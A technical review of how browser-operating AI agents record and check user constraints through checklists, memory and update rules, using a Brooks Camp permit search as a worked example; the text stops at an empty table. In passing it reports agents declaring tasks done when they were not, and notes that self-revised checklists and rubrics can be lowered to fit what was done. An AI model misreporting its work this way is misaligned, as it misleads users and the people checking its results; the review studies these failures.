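# How web agents keep track of a task's constraints: checklists, memory and their failures

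## What a web agent has to remember

A web agent is a system in which a language model operates a web browser for a user, reading pages and clicking, typing and scrolling. People give web agents tasks that span many pages, such as comparing used cars, pricing a parcel delivery or finding out whether a campground has room. The request usually includes constraints that the agent must satisfy, such as a date, a group size, a price limit or an action it must avoid. The user states these once, at the start, and the agent may need one twenty clicks later, on a page that doesn't mention it.

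How well current agents perform depends heavily on the task. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best models score 98% on 52 office tasks in the browser. They lose most of the remaining points by misreading the page, and they usually report the work as done anyway. Scores are lower on the open web. In *EverydayBench* (2026), the strongest of 23 agent configurations passed 54.55% of 77 tasks on live sites, though this pass rate doesn't separate forgotten constraints from other failures.

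### The cycle of page and action

At each step of a task, the agent's system assembles a prompt, the model picks one action, the browser carries it out, and the resulting page goes into the next prompt. *Read More, Think More* (2026) writes the model's part as a policy, π(aₜ | I, oₜ, (o₀, a₀), …, (oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)). The action aₜ depends on the instruction I, the current page oₜ, and the earlier pairs of page and action. The cycle repeats until the model chooses an action that ends the attempt or the system reaches a step limit. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) adds execution errors and too many repeated actions as stopping conditions. An episode is one attempt at one task, from first page to last.

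The page can reach the model as HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's elements. Each shows only part of the site's state, so *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) treats web navigation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for making decisions in a changing situation with incomplete observations. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) does the same and notes that pages may also change unpredictably, without any action by the agent.

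In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites whose full state a program can record. They divided that state into the agent's position in the interface (address, search and filter settings, open dialogs) and the item attributes the agent has had a chance to see. They also planted decoys that match the target's title, price and category on the results page and differ only in a detail such as the seller or the delivery policy, which appears on the item's own page. An agent looking for a bag from a particular seller therefore has to open these pages one by one and keep track of what it found on each.

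Keeping track is hard because a language model carries nothing from one step to the next except what the system puts in the prompt. *TimeWarp* (2026) gives the usual reason for not putting in everything: several full pages can confuse the model or overflow its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Agents therefore often see only the latest page and their own earlier responses. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that these agents keep a fact from an earlier page only if they wrote it down.

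A web agent usually retains the request itself. *Avenir-Web* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent whose prompt repeats the task at every step, along with a short plan, standing rules, previous actions and the state of a checklist. The words "group of 4" are therefore always in the prompt. The agent can still lose track of whether it has entered a four anywhere, on which page, and whether the site accepted it.

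### Online-Mind2Web

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark used to test Avenir-Web and many other agents. The benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, and agents attempt them on the live sites instead of saved copies. Tasks are rated by how many steps a human annotator needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to 5 steps, the 143 medium ones took 6 to 10, and the 74 hard ones took 11 or more.

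Each task names a site to start from. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team behind the leaderboard, tells entrants not to start from Google Search, which could lead an agent to do the task on another site. Similar shortcuts had inflated agents' scores before. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple search agent that typed one query into Google and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager, an older benchmark. On a sample from Online-Mind2Web, it solved 22% of the tasks overall and only about 3% of the hard ones.

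Tests on live sites keep changing. The dataset card for *Online-Mind2Web* lists 36 tasks replaced on 3 November 2025 alone, because they were no longer valid or their sites had added CAPTCHAs, and more replacements followed over the next two months. Some sites also block automated visitors. *Back to Basics* (2026) left out nine such sites, and with them 20 tasks, and warned that its scores are not comparable with scores on the full set. The 92.8% success rate in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* should likewise be compared cautiously with the 61% reached by the best agent in the 2025 study, although a gap that wide must mostly reflect better agents.

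### Kinds of constraint

The benchmark's tasks differ in what an agent must do to confirm that it has met a constraint. The simplest case is a constraint with a single value. One task asks for the FedEx Ground rate for a 3-pound package from zip code 10019 to zip code 90028, and the agent can check each of those numbers in its field. A range, such as model years 2004 to 2012 for a used Mercedes-Benz, works the same way, except that the agent must check both ends.

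Other tasks require the agent to choose among candidates, such as the cheapest monitor, the top-rated hotel, or the open issue with the most comments in a software repository. The agent can't tell from a monitor's own page whether it is the cheapest. It needs either a sorted list or a record of the candidates it has already seen, so choosing demands more memory than finding a single value.

Scope is the requirement to cover every matching entry and no others. An agent asked to show Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, fails if it leaves out the Hondas. It also fails if it includes a car in California, as one agent did. An agent that has to process entries one at a time also needs a record of its progress. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) proposes a record that keeps the eligibility rules separate from the items and marks each item as remaining, finished or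 skipped.

Prohibitions are difficult in a different way, because the agent never finishes obeying one. Avenir-Web's standing rules forbid it to log in, sign up or supply credentials, and require it to stop and report failure if a login form appears. This ban applies on every page, and no page can show that it has been fulfilled.

Real requests mix these kinds of constraint. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes an agent shopping for the cheapest black leather sofa with at least three seats and at least four stars. This request contains four values and a choice, and the agent has to make the choice last, because a cheaper sofa with two seats doesn't qualify. *WebNavigator* (2026) sorts constraints differently, having its model label each one as time, quantity, entity, logic or other. Those labels follow the wording of the request, which probably makes them easy for a model to assign. But they put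 a ranking such as "top-1" in the same class as a numerical limit, and the two need different evidence.

### Ten steps at Brooks Camp

Li and colleagues publish a full trace of one Avenir-Web episode on recreation.gov, a booking site for campgrounds and permits on US public land. The user wants to "check permit availability for a group of 4" at Brooks Camp, in Katmai National Park in Alaska, "for next Saturday". The request specifies a place, a group size and a date, and the agent has to convert "next Saturday" to a calendar date before entering it in a form.

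| Step | What the agent does | Date in the form | Group size in the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types "Brooks Camp Katmai" into the search bar | no form yet | no form yet |
| 2 | Opens the "Brooks Camp Camping Permit" result | not entered | not entered |
| 3 | Clicks the "Entry Date" field | not entered | not entered |
| 4 | Clicks the calendar icon in that field | not entered | not entered |
| 5 | Clicks "31" | 31 | not entered |
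| 6 | Clicks "Check Availability" | 31 | not entered |
| 7 | Clicks "Add Group Members" | 31 | not entered |
| 8 | Types "4" into the guest counter | 31 | typed, not applied |
| 9 | Clicks "Close" to apply the number | 31 | 4 |
| 10 | Finds zero availability and stops, with status "success" | 31 | 4 |

The agent clicks "Check Availability" at step 6 but sets the group size only at steps 7 to 9. If it had read the results after step 6 and stopped, its answer would have accounted only for the date. The availability grid updated when the agent set the group size to four, but a site that updates results only when the button is clicked would have kept showing the old ones.

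The difference could matter in season. According to the National Park Service's *Brooks Camp Campground Frequently Asked Questions*, the campground takes 60 people and has no designated sites, so places are presumably counted per person. Three free places would then be enough for a couple but not for a group of four.

On the date in this run, though, the group size almost certainly made no difference. The suffix on the task's identifier marks it as one of the replacements that the benchmark's maintainers made on 3 November 2025, and the Avenir-Web preprint is dated 3 February 2026. The only Saturday the 31st between those dates is 31 January 2026, which is outside the season of 1 May to 31 October given on the official page for the *Brooks Camp Camping Permit*, so a party of one would have found nothing either. Li and colleagues credit the checklist and the memory with keeping the agent to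 the group of four and the date, and the trace does show it entering both. But the final answer would have been the same if the agent had forgotten the group size, so the correct outcome is weak evidence that it remembered.

### Where a constraint can live

At step 6, the group size was in the user's request but missing from the site's form. A constraint can also appear in the agent's own record, meaning any notes, checklist or summary the system keeps. Its value can differ across these three places, and the right response depends on which two disagree.

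An agent can misinterpret a constraint when it records it. "Next Saturday", said on a Wednesday, means the coming Saturday to some people and the one after it to others. If the agent writes down the wrong date, it can fill in the form perfectly and pass every check against its own notes. Even an accurate record can go out of date if the requirements change during the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes a purchase order in which a chat message overrides an earlier rule partway through and a later correction changes the budget and vendor constraints again.

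The form can also be wrong when the agent's record is correct. Xue and colleagues describe OpenAI's agent Operator looking for black blazers on Uniqlo's site. It meant to select black but selected blue, then noticed and corrected the error. Whenever Avenir-Web types into a field, it reads the value back from the browser and counts the action as failed if the text does not match what it meant to type. This check catches typing errors but misses a four that should have been a five, because the agent supplies the value used for comparison. A correct value in a field also doesn't guarantee that the site is using it, as the gap between steps 8 and 9 at Brooks Camp shows.

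An outside check can test whether the agent met the constraints without using the agent's own record. The evaluation prompt in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) compares the requested value of each constraint with the value visible on the agent's final page. This comparison would catch an error that Operator made, searching for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the user wanted 2004 to 2012. It would not show whether the agent misread the request or mishandled the control on the page.

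### Drift and premature completion

Drift occurs when an agent's actions gradually depart from the request during an episode. In an example from *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026), a shopping agent had to put together a set of products under one overall budget. Working by clicks, it returned a set that exceeded the budget. The paper's explanation is that intermediate values, such as a running total, are rarely explicit in a long series of clicks, so the agent can drop a constraint or change the calculation without noticing. The paper uses two case studies to argue that sites should instead offer functions that return structured data. The example illustrates how drift happens, but two case studies cannot show how often it does.

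Premature completion means stopping, or taking the final action, before the result meets every constraint. *AndroidReality* (2026) describes a case on a phone, where agents work in much the same cycle as on the web. A model had to set the screen brightness to its maximum. It opened the settings panel, but then a message notification appeared. Dismissing the notification left the model on the home screen, where it declared success without having touched the brightness slider.

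*AndroidReality* classifies this case as "goal drift", with some reason, since the interruption pulled the agent off course before it stopped. One episode can contain both failures, but they are worth separating because a drifting agent still has steps left in which to recover, unlike one that has stopped.

Stopping is also different from taking the final action. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines "premature termination" as ending before the required end conditions hold. Chung and colleagues use "premature commit" for taking the task's final action when a successful run, in the same state, would have done something else first. In the Brooks Camp example, the user only wanted to know about availability, so an early stop could at worst have produced a wrong answer. A mistaken purchase may do permanent damage, as in Kim and colleagues' example of a nonrefundable plane ticket.

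## Turning a request into checklist items

A checklist helps an agent track only the constraints on the list. If the list for the Brooks Camp task leaves out the group size of four, the agent can complete every item and still give an answer for the wrong number of people.

### How Avenir-Web writes its checklist

Avenir-Web writes its checklist before the agent's first action. Li and colleagues describe four stages:

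1. The system sends a language model the task description and asks for 2 to 6 "atomic outcome states" of at most ten words each, in JSON, a text format that programs can read.
2. A refinement pass splits complex sentences into separate items and removes items that state similar goals.
3. The system marks every item as pending.
4. If the model still hasn't produced a valid list after retries, the system falls back on a fixed list of general checkpoints for carrying out and completing a task.

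The fixed list contains none of the user's constraints. In the Brooks Camp example, it would include neither the date nor the group size, so an agent could complete every item without entering either. The request itself would stay in the prompt, but the agent would have no record of which parts it had dealt with.

*Avenir-UX* (Tan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives more rules from the checklist prompt. The system builds on Avenir-Web and has an agent try out a website and report how easy it is to use. The prompt requires each item to be an observable state, not an action, and forbids the model from inventing requirements. In one reported run, a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote the checklist.

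A single item can hold several constraints and still fit the length limits. "Rate shown is FedEx Ground, 3 lb, 10019 to 90028" covers the whole FedEx task from Online-Mind2Web in ten words. The refinement pass may be a bigger risk for that task. It removes similar goals, and it might delete either "Origin zip code is 10019" or "Destination zip code is 90028" because they are worded almost alike. Li and colleagues don't explain how the pass measures similarity.

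### Outcomes instead of clicks

Li and colleagues want checklist items to stay valid whichever route the agent takes through a site. In the published Brooks Camp run, the agent set the date by opening a calendar and clicking "31", but on another attempt it might type the date. The item "Click 31 in the calendar" would then stay open even though the date was right. It would also be completed if the agent clicked 31 in the wrong month. "Entry date shows 31 January 2026" avoids both errors because it depends only on the date shown.

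A checklist item that requires a click can also be completed too early. The agent clicked "Check Availability" at step 6, before it had set the group size.

Two other projects follow the same rule. *Gecko* (2026), which generates checklists for assistants that call software tools, calls for "verifiable outcomes/evidence, not procedures" and rules out items that require a particular tool. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark in which the user changes the goal partway through, defines its milestones by the state of the site. It also avoids requiring a particular result, so a finished search can count even if it finds nothing. At Brooks Camp the correct answer was that no places were free, so an item reading "Permit available for group of 4" could never have been true.

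Advice about clicks is still useful, and Avenir-Web keeps it in a separate plan. Before the episode starts, another model searches the site's help pages and forums and writes two to four instructions, such as scrolling to the footer to find a careers link. If the advice is wrong, the agent can ignore it without changing its record of what the user wants.

Prohibitions fit this scheme badly because they describe what should not happen. Avenir-Web bases the checklist strictly on the task description and puts its ban on logins elsewhere in the prompt. *Gecko*'s generator draws items from both the request and the policy the assistant must follow. A prohibition in the user's own request, such as not adding insurance to a car rental, would belong on Avenir-Web's checklist too, but the agent could not properly mark it complete until the end of the task.

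### One item per constraint, or one for several

Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd, a model that writes a checklist for a task and then scores a web agent's actions against it. They deliberately keep the checklist items coarse, merging actions such as "filter A" and "filter B" into one subgoal, "filtering", so that the checklist doesn't depend on one site's layout or on the order of the filters. For example, one shop may have separate menus for color and size while another expects both in the search box, and "filtering" describes progress on either.

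Each checklist item covers more steps as tasks get longer. In the training data, the median expert run grows from about 5 steps on easy tasks to about 20 on hard ones, but the usual checklist grows only from 3 or 4 items to 4 or 5. An item on a hard task covers four or five steps on average, enough for an agent to enter several values and get one wrong.

A checklist item that reads only "Filtering" also omits the values to filter by. When OpenAI's Operator searched for cars from 2001 to 2012 instead of 2004 to 2012, it would have satisfied that item despite using the wrong years. An item reading "Model years shown are 2004 to 2012" would have given it the correct range to compare with the page. Writing one item per constraint also gives each constraint its own status, so the agent can see which ones are outstanding.

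Fine items have drawbacks too. They use up the limit of six faster, they may depend on separate controls that a site doesn't have, and they can overlap. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built to score finished episodes against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. When the criteria depended on one another, one early mistake lost points under several of them. Overlap does less harm while an agent is still working, because two open items caused by the same wrong date will still lead it to that date.

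A merged item can name its values. Kim and colleagues prompted their comparison models to combine related filters, but with "clear criteria verifying all required conditions". Each item has a title and a short description, which can hold the values. But the merged filters share one status, so the agent can't tell from "in progress" which filter is missing.

How detailed checklist items should be probably depends on what the checklist is for. Coarse items suit Web-Shepherd because it has to recognize partial progress on many different sites. An agent that uses its checklist to decide whether it has finished needs items that include the values. The case for each level of detail rests on argument, because neither Kim and colleagues nor Li and colleagues test one against the other.

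### Two checklists for Brooks Camp

Li and colleagues do not publish a checklist for their Brooks Camp run. The two checklists below are illustrations written for this report, within Avenir-Web's limits. Their statuses are the ones a careful reader of the published trace would assign.

| Checklist | Item | After step 6 | After step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Brooks Camp permit page is open | completed | completed |
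| Coarse | Search filters are applied | completed | completed |
| Coarse | Permit availability is shown | completed | completed |
| Fine | Permit page is for Brooks Camp, Katmai | completed | completed |
| Fine | Entry date shows Saturday 31 January 2026 | completed | completed |
| Fine | Group size shows 4 | pending | completed |
| Fine | Availability shown matches 31 January and group of 4 | pending | completed |

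The coarse list is complete at step 6, when the agent has entered a date and the site has displayed availability. An agent that stopped there would have completed every item but ignored the group size. Even if "filters" is read strictly to mean all the filters, the item doesn't list them, so the model that updates the checklist would have to work them out from the request again.

The last item on the fine list is useful even though the date and the group size already have their own items. In a second run of the same task, Tan and colleagues gave the Brooks Camp request to their own agent, which took 14 steps and ended with displayed results that did not match the input fields. In that situation, an agent could complete both field items correctly and then report the availability for a different request. Only an item about the results themselves would remain incomplete.

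### From "next Saturday" to a date

The fine list replaces the user's phrase "next Saturday" with a calendar date, which can be checked against the dates shown on the form.

Avenir-Web's checklist prompt takes only the task description as input, not the current date. If the task is for "next Saturday", the model can copy that phrase into the checklist item or guess the date. If it copies the phrase, the model that fills in the form and the model that updates the checklist must each convert it to a date later, and they may get different dates.

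Converting a phrase like "next Saturday" to a date requires knowing today's date and deciding what "next" means. The agent in the published run clicked "31", which was the coming Saturday if the run took place on Wednesday 28 January 2026, or the Saturday after that if it took place a week earlier. The trace doesn't give the date of the run, so we can't tell which reading the agent followed.

A system could convert the user's wording into a date once, at the start, with ordinary date arithmetic, and write the result into the checklist item. Including the weekday helps catch arithmetic errors, because the system can check on the page's calendar whether the 31st is a Saturday. The system may still have misunderstood which Saturday the user meant, so it would help to keep the original words next to the date and tell the user which Saturday it checked.

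### Invented, missing and unconfirmable items

Kim and colleagues studied 30 successful and 30 failed runs and listed invented checklist items among the three most common sources of error. Some items assumed that a site had a filter when it didn't. One checklist referred to a customer reviews section and a product page that didn't exist, so the scores based on it were wrong.

This is likely with Web-Shepherd because it writes checklists from the instruction and the address of the starting page, without seeing the page. Its training data may add to the problem. For 851 tasks, GPT-4o wrote the checklist from a record of a person doing the task on the real site. Kim and colleagues then added about 1,000 instructions from an older dataset, Mind2Web, and more instructions written by a model, which brought the total to 3,600 checklists. About three quarters of the checklists therefore seem to come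 from an instruction alone, and they may have taught Web-Shepherd to guess what a site offers.

Rosset and colleagues found the same fault in rubrics and call the invented requirements "phantom criteria". An agent that meets all four real criteria but fails one phantom criterion of equal weight scores 80%, even though it did the task perfectly. During an episode, a phantom item may make the agent look for a control that doesn't exist.

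A rule against inventing requirements doesn't always stop a system from inventing them. Tan and colleagues publish a checklist that their system generated for the task of finding the guidelines for submitting new releases to Discogs, a music database and marketplace. The items were "Homepage Loading", "Help Section Visibility" and "Submit Guidelines Discovery". The user had asked only for the last. The first was presumably true almost from the start, and the second assumes a particular route to the page. Neither did any harm, since the agent found the page in four steps and the task had hardly any constraints to lose track of. A checklist in this style for the Brooks Camp task would look much like the coarse one above.

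Missing items are harder to notice because nothing on the list shows that they are missing. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o compare generated checklists with reference checklists and rate them from 1 to 5 on validity (no wrong or irrelevant items), granularity (no needless detail) and goal coverage (all key steps present). All seven sources of checklists scored lowest on coverage, from 2.74 for an early version of Web-Shepherd to 3.97 for the best source.

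These ratings may well understate the loss of constraints. If the reference checklists merge filters, as the training data does, a generated checklist can leave out a price limit and still match its reference. The granularity rating penalizes only excessive detail, so a list with one item per constraint could even score worse. A more direct test would label the constraints in the request, as *WebNavigator* does, and check that each one appears in the checklist.

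Some items match the request but can't be confirmed from the page. *VeriCUA* (2026), which checks the work of agents that operate computers, gives the example of a request to save a note. The request doesn't specify which view of the application would show that the note was saved. *VeriCUA* therefore allows each requirement to be judged met, unmet or unknown. Avenir-Web has no status for missing evidence, so such an item must stay pending or take a status that the page doesn't support.

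Rewording a checklist item can sometimes solve the problem. On a site that sorts by price, "Monitor is the cheapest" can become "Monitor is first when sorted by lowest price", which can be checked on the results page.

### Checklist quality and scoring accuracy

Kim and colleagues also measured how much checklist quality affects a model that scores actions. At each step, the model rated five candidate actions, one of which came from an expert. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the model, with text input, rated the expert's action highest. Random guessing would score 20%. The first three columns of results cover parts of Mind2Web, and the last covers WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites.

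| Scoring model | Checklist | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 28.8 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | generated | 39.4 | 32.4 | 36.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | reference | 46.5 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 53.6 |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | generated | 80.3 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 94.2 |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | reference | 82.4 | 80.4 | 85.9 | 95.7 |

For GPT-4o, most of the benefit came from having a good checklist. A reference checklist raised its accuracy by 16 to 26 points over having none, while a generated one raised it by 3 to 11 points on Mind2Web and lowered it by 3 points on WebArena. These differences may partly reflect a change in scoring method, because without a checklist GPT-4o rated actions on a five-point scale instead of marking items.

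Web-Shepherd lost less, between 2 and 9 points, when it worked from generated checklists. But the losses add up over an episode. On the cross-domain tasks, the share of episodes in which it chose correctly at every step fell from 61.2% to 43.8%.

Higher-rated checklists didn't always go with smaller losses in accuracy. GPT-4o's checklists were rated 4.16 overall and Web-Shepherd 8B's 3.91, yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell far more when generated checklists replaced the reference ones, assuming that each model used its own. One possible reason is that GPT-4o did the rating and may be biased toward its own style. Another is that Web-Shepherd learned to write checklists and to score with them together, so errors in its own checklists may affect its scores less.

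In one exception to this pattern, the smaller 3B version did better on WebArena with generated checklists (89.9%) than with the references (85.5%). That part of the test has only 69 steps, so the difference is three steps. More importantly for constraints, the whole test measures agreement with an expert's next action. A checklist could omit the group size and still do well if the omission didn't change which action looked best.

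### Revising the checklist during the episode

Avenir-Web never rewrites a checklist item. In its notation, the checklist at step *t* is a set of pairs (mᵢ, sᵢ,ₜ), where mᵢ is the wording of an item and sᵢ,ₜ is its status. Only the status changes with *t*, so an item that assumes a filter that doesn't exist stays on the list until the episode ends.

One remedy is to look at the site before writing the list. *WebOperator* (2025) uses Web-Shepherd's method but generates the checklist from both the instruction and the first page. *VeriCUA* inspects the application with its own tools before writing its requirements. It also separates what the user asked for from where to find the evidence. In the note example, the requirements are that the note has the right text and was saved, while the folder *VeriCUA* discovers is only a place to look for that evidence.

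A shop's first page may not show the filters that appear later with the search results. So *WebDART* (2025) has its agent check at every step whether its objective or plan needs revising, for instance because a sort menu has appeared. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* arranges subgoals in a tree and has a model repair it during the task, first removing subgoals that proved infeasible and then adding untried ones. In *AdaPRA* (2026), which applies this kind of revision to data analysis, a reviewing agent can add, change or retire rubric items during the task. The working agent must then act on each problem the reviewer raises or explain in one line why it doesn't apply yet.

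Revising a checklist can correct an invented item, but it can also delete a real one. Suppose an agent must find a bag from a particular seller and discovers that the site has no seller filter. It should drop "Seller filter is applied" and keep "Bag is from the requested seller", which it can check by opening the product pages. A system that drops items it judges infeasible could easily remove both.

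An agent that revises its own checklist partway through a task might also lower the requirements to match what it has already done. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote a rubric and scored an episode in the same call, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. They now generate the rubric from the task alone, before the model sees the attempt. *WebOperator* avoids this risk by writing the list from the first page, before the agent has acted. *VeriCUA* may not avoid it, since its inspection can include the recorded steps of the attempt it is about to check.

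Rosset and colleagues account for some foreseeable changes by marking criteria as conditional. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are unavailable. After the attempt, the scoring program drops the criteria whose conditions weren't met. Because the user gave both alternatives, nobody has to invent a new requirement if the shop has no organic blueberries.

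The user may also change the request. *DynaRev* builds each milestone from the cumulative goal, which is the original instruction plus any revisions so far. If the Brooks Camp user wrote "make it Sunday" halfway through, a checklist maintained this way would replace the date in two of the four fine items and keep the group of four.

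## Updating the checklist after each action

During an episode, the agent uses the statuses in the checklist to see which constraints are still open. If the system marks a constraint completed too soon, the agent may never return to it. The agent may also waste steps repeating work if the system leaves a finished constraint open.

### Avenir-Web's update rule

After every action, Avenir-Web computes a new checklist from the old one. Li and colleagues write the rule as

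Cₜ₊₁ = F(Cₜ, aₜ, oₜ, Sₜ)

- Cₜ is the checklist at step *t*, meaning the wording of each item together with its status.
- aₜ is the action the agent has just carried out, such as a click on "31".
- oₜ is the observed outcome of that action, which reaches the model as a success flag and any error message.
- Sₜ is the current state of the page.
- F is the function that turns these four inputs into the next checklist, Cₜ₊₁.

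F is a language model. Avenir-Web's main configuration chooses actions with Gemini 3 Pro but updates the checklist with Qwen-3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, to keep the delay short. The smaller model's prompt contains the action and its outcome, the recent actions, text from the page and the checklist, but not the user's request. If an item reads only "Search filters are applied", the model can't look up which filters the user wanted.

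The model can assign four statuses. "Completed" means that the page fully satisfies the item, and "in progress" means that it partly does. "Pending" means that the agent has not started the item or that the item has been reset, so the model can withdraw an earlier mark. Unlike the other statuses, "failed" is defined in the prompt by the action instead of the item. If a click on "31" misses, the date item can become "failed" even though the agent only needs to click again.

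The prompt also requires the model to update exactly one item per action, the one "most directly affected". The model returns that item's identifier, its new status and a brief reason. Li and colleagues say this limit minimizes delay and keeps the checklist reliable, but they don't compare it with updating several items at once.

### Four checks for failed actions

Avenir-Web uses four checks to decide whether an action failed. The table applies them to the Brooks Camp booking form, using hypothetical errors.

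| Check | How it works | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution errors | The browser reports a missing element, a timeout or a blocked click | A pop-up covers the calendar icon | The agent clicks the wrong date |
| Page comparison | The system compares the page before and after the action | "Check Availability" does nothing | The agent opens the wrong permit |
| Reading back | The system reads typed text from the field | The guest counter drops the "4" | The site shows the "4" but hasn't applied it |
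| Failure patterns | The system looks for repeated identical failures or a high recent failure rate | The agent keeps clicking a dead button | Every action works, but on the wrong month |

The page comparison covers visible text, interactive elements, keyboard focus, the address, the scroll position and pop-ups. If a click or typed entry changes none of them, Avenir-Web counts the action as a failure even when the browser reported no error. The system passes confirmed failures to the checklist and adds a note to the agent's memory. The check for patterns instead produces a warning to change strategy or end the task.

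Actions that do nothing are common enough to justify the comparison. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark that uses live websites. With the small model gpt-5-nano, 34.2% of actions left the page's underlying structure unchanged.

The comparison can also raise false alarms. If an agent clicks a date that is already selected, the page may not change, and Avenir-Web would then report a failure even though the date is right.

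### Why a changed page isn't enough

A wrong action can change the page as much as a right one. If the agent clicks "30" instead of "31", the calendar responds normally and the field shows a new date. Aghzal and colleagues describe an agent that had to filter for the "Safety department" but clicked a button labeled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices. The address and the text both changed, so a check that looked only for a change would have passed. Another agent entered a ZIP code and moved on without looking at the search result.

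A stricter check compares the page with what the action was supposed to achieve. *EchoPath* (2026), a system for operating desktop software, gives a model the screenshots from before and after each action. The model decides whether the expected outcome succeeded, progressed, is still pending or is blocked. EchoPath instructs the model not to infer success from assumed keyboard focus, whereas a change of focus is enough to pass Avenir-Web's comparison. But an agent that has the wrong date will expect that date to appear, so the system also needs a checklist item with the right one.

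It also helps to separate entering a value from getting the site to accept it. Chen, Li and Qin (2026), in *From Interaction to Capability*, treat text in a form as a draft and a click on "Save" as an attempt. They count a result only when the application confirms it, and their prompt states that the "disappearance of a form alone is not confirmation". In the Brooks Camp task, the "4" in the guest counter at step 8 is a draft, and the click on "Close" at step 9 is an attempt to apply it. The form confirms the change when it shows a group of four after the panel has closed.

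### Brooks Camp, step by step

The next table follows the fine checklist for Brooks Camp through the published run. The statuses are again illustrative and assume that the model makes the best update it can while changing only one item per action.

| Step | What the agent does | Permit page is for Brooks Camp | Entry date shows 31 January | Group size shows 4 | Availability matches date and group |
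|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types "Brooks Camp Katmai" | in progress | pending | pending | pending |
| 2 | Opens the permit result | completed | pending | pending | pending |
| 3 | Clicks the "Entry Date" field | completed | in progress | pending | pending |
| 4 | Clicks the calendar icon | completed | in progress | pending | pending |
| 5 | Clicks "31" | completed | completed | pending | pending |
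| 6 | Clicks "Check Availability" | completed | completed | pending | in progress |
| 7 | Clicks "Add Group Members" | completed | completed | in progress | in progress |
| 8 | Types "4" | completed | completed | in progress | in progress |
| 9 | Clicks "Close" | completed | completed | completed | in progress |
| 10 | Stops and reports no availability | completed | completed | completed | completed, if an update follows the last action |

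Step 6 is the hardest to judge. The page shows an availability grid, so a model could easily mark the last item completed. To avoid that mistake, it has to compare the item, which mentions a group of four, with the form, which doesn't yet show one.

At step 9, closing the panel applied the group size and refreshed the grid, which completed two checklist items at once. The rule allows only one update, so the checklist is one item behind when the agent decides whether to stop. This does little harm, since at worst the agent looks again at a page that already has the answer.

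### Stale marks

The one-item limit is more dangerous when an action completes one item and undoes another, because the undone item can keep a stale mark. A stale mark is a status that was right when the system assigned it but became wrong because of a later event.

One could have arisen in the Brooks Camp run if the last checklist item had read "Availability shown matches the form" and the site had refreshed its results only when the agent clicked "Check Availability".

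| | After step 6 | After step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Group size in the form | default | 4 |
| Group size used for the results | default | default |
| Correct status of "Group size shows 4" | pending | completed |
| Correct status of "Availability shown matches the form" | completed | pending |
| Statuses under the one-item rule | both correct | group size completed, availability still completed |

After step 9, the model needs to mark the group-size item completed and reset the availability item. It will probably update the group-size item, since that is the one "most directly affected" by closing the panel. Every item then reads "completed" while the page shows availability for the wrong number of people. If the model reset the availability item instead, the group-size item would wrongly stay open, but the agent would have a reason to keep checking. When a system can make only one update, it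 is safer to reset an item that is wrongly marked completed.

This failure is hypothetical, based on the wording of the rule. Li and colleagues don't report observing it, and in their run the grid refreshed by itself. A later update could also correct the mark, but only if the agent takes another action after step 10 and the model picks the availability item.

Checklist marks can easily go stale on web pages, because one control often changes what another part of the page shows. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) generates artificial websites and checks that every search, filter or sort action also resets the page number. Suppose an agent is listing all the Nissans and Hondas for sale and has marked the first three pages of results as read. If it then sorts by price, the cars move to different pages, and the mark no longer shows which cars it has seen.

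### Checking every item again

The most direct remedy is to re-check the whole list after each action, as *WebOperator* does when it scores an agent's actions. A language model acting as judge receives the previous statuses and labels every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No".

Even this can leave stale marks in place, because the judge's prompt allows a "Yes" if the agent satisfied an item "either in the current response or previously". In the Brooks Camp example, a model following that instruction could keep the availability mark because it was correct at step 6. To prevent this, the prompt would have to allow a "Yes" only if the item is still true.

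However, one reason to let old marks stand is that a single screenshot can't show what is on an unopened tab or in a saved record that the page doesn't display, as Abrich (2026) points out in *Screenshots Are Not State*. A FedEx results page might list a price without repeating both zip codes, so a model that re-checked everything against that page alone could withdraw two correct marks. Abrich's system can reopen a saved record and read its values, but this takes extra steps and is only safe if reopening the page doesn't submit anything.

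Re-checking should take little extra computation, because Avenir-Web already calls a model after every step and sends it the page and the whole checklist. The checklist has at most six items, so a full re-check would add only a few short entries to the reply. The output format already allows a list of updates, so developers could lift the limit by editing the prompt.

Some evidence from another setting suggests that keeping a fuller record can save at least as much work as it adds. In *Omni-Workspace*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents complete 380 tasks using folders of documents, images, audio and video. As it worked, the agent updated a record of each requirement, listing the condition for completing it, the information found and the remaining gaps. The table compares the full system with a version without this record.

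| Model | Record of requirements | Score (0–100) | Turns per task | Output tokens (thousands) | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
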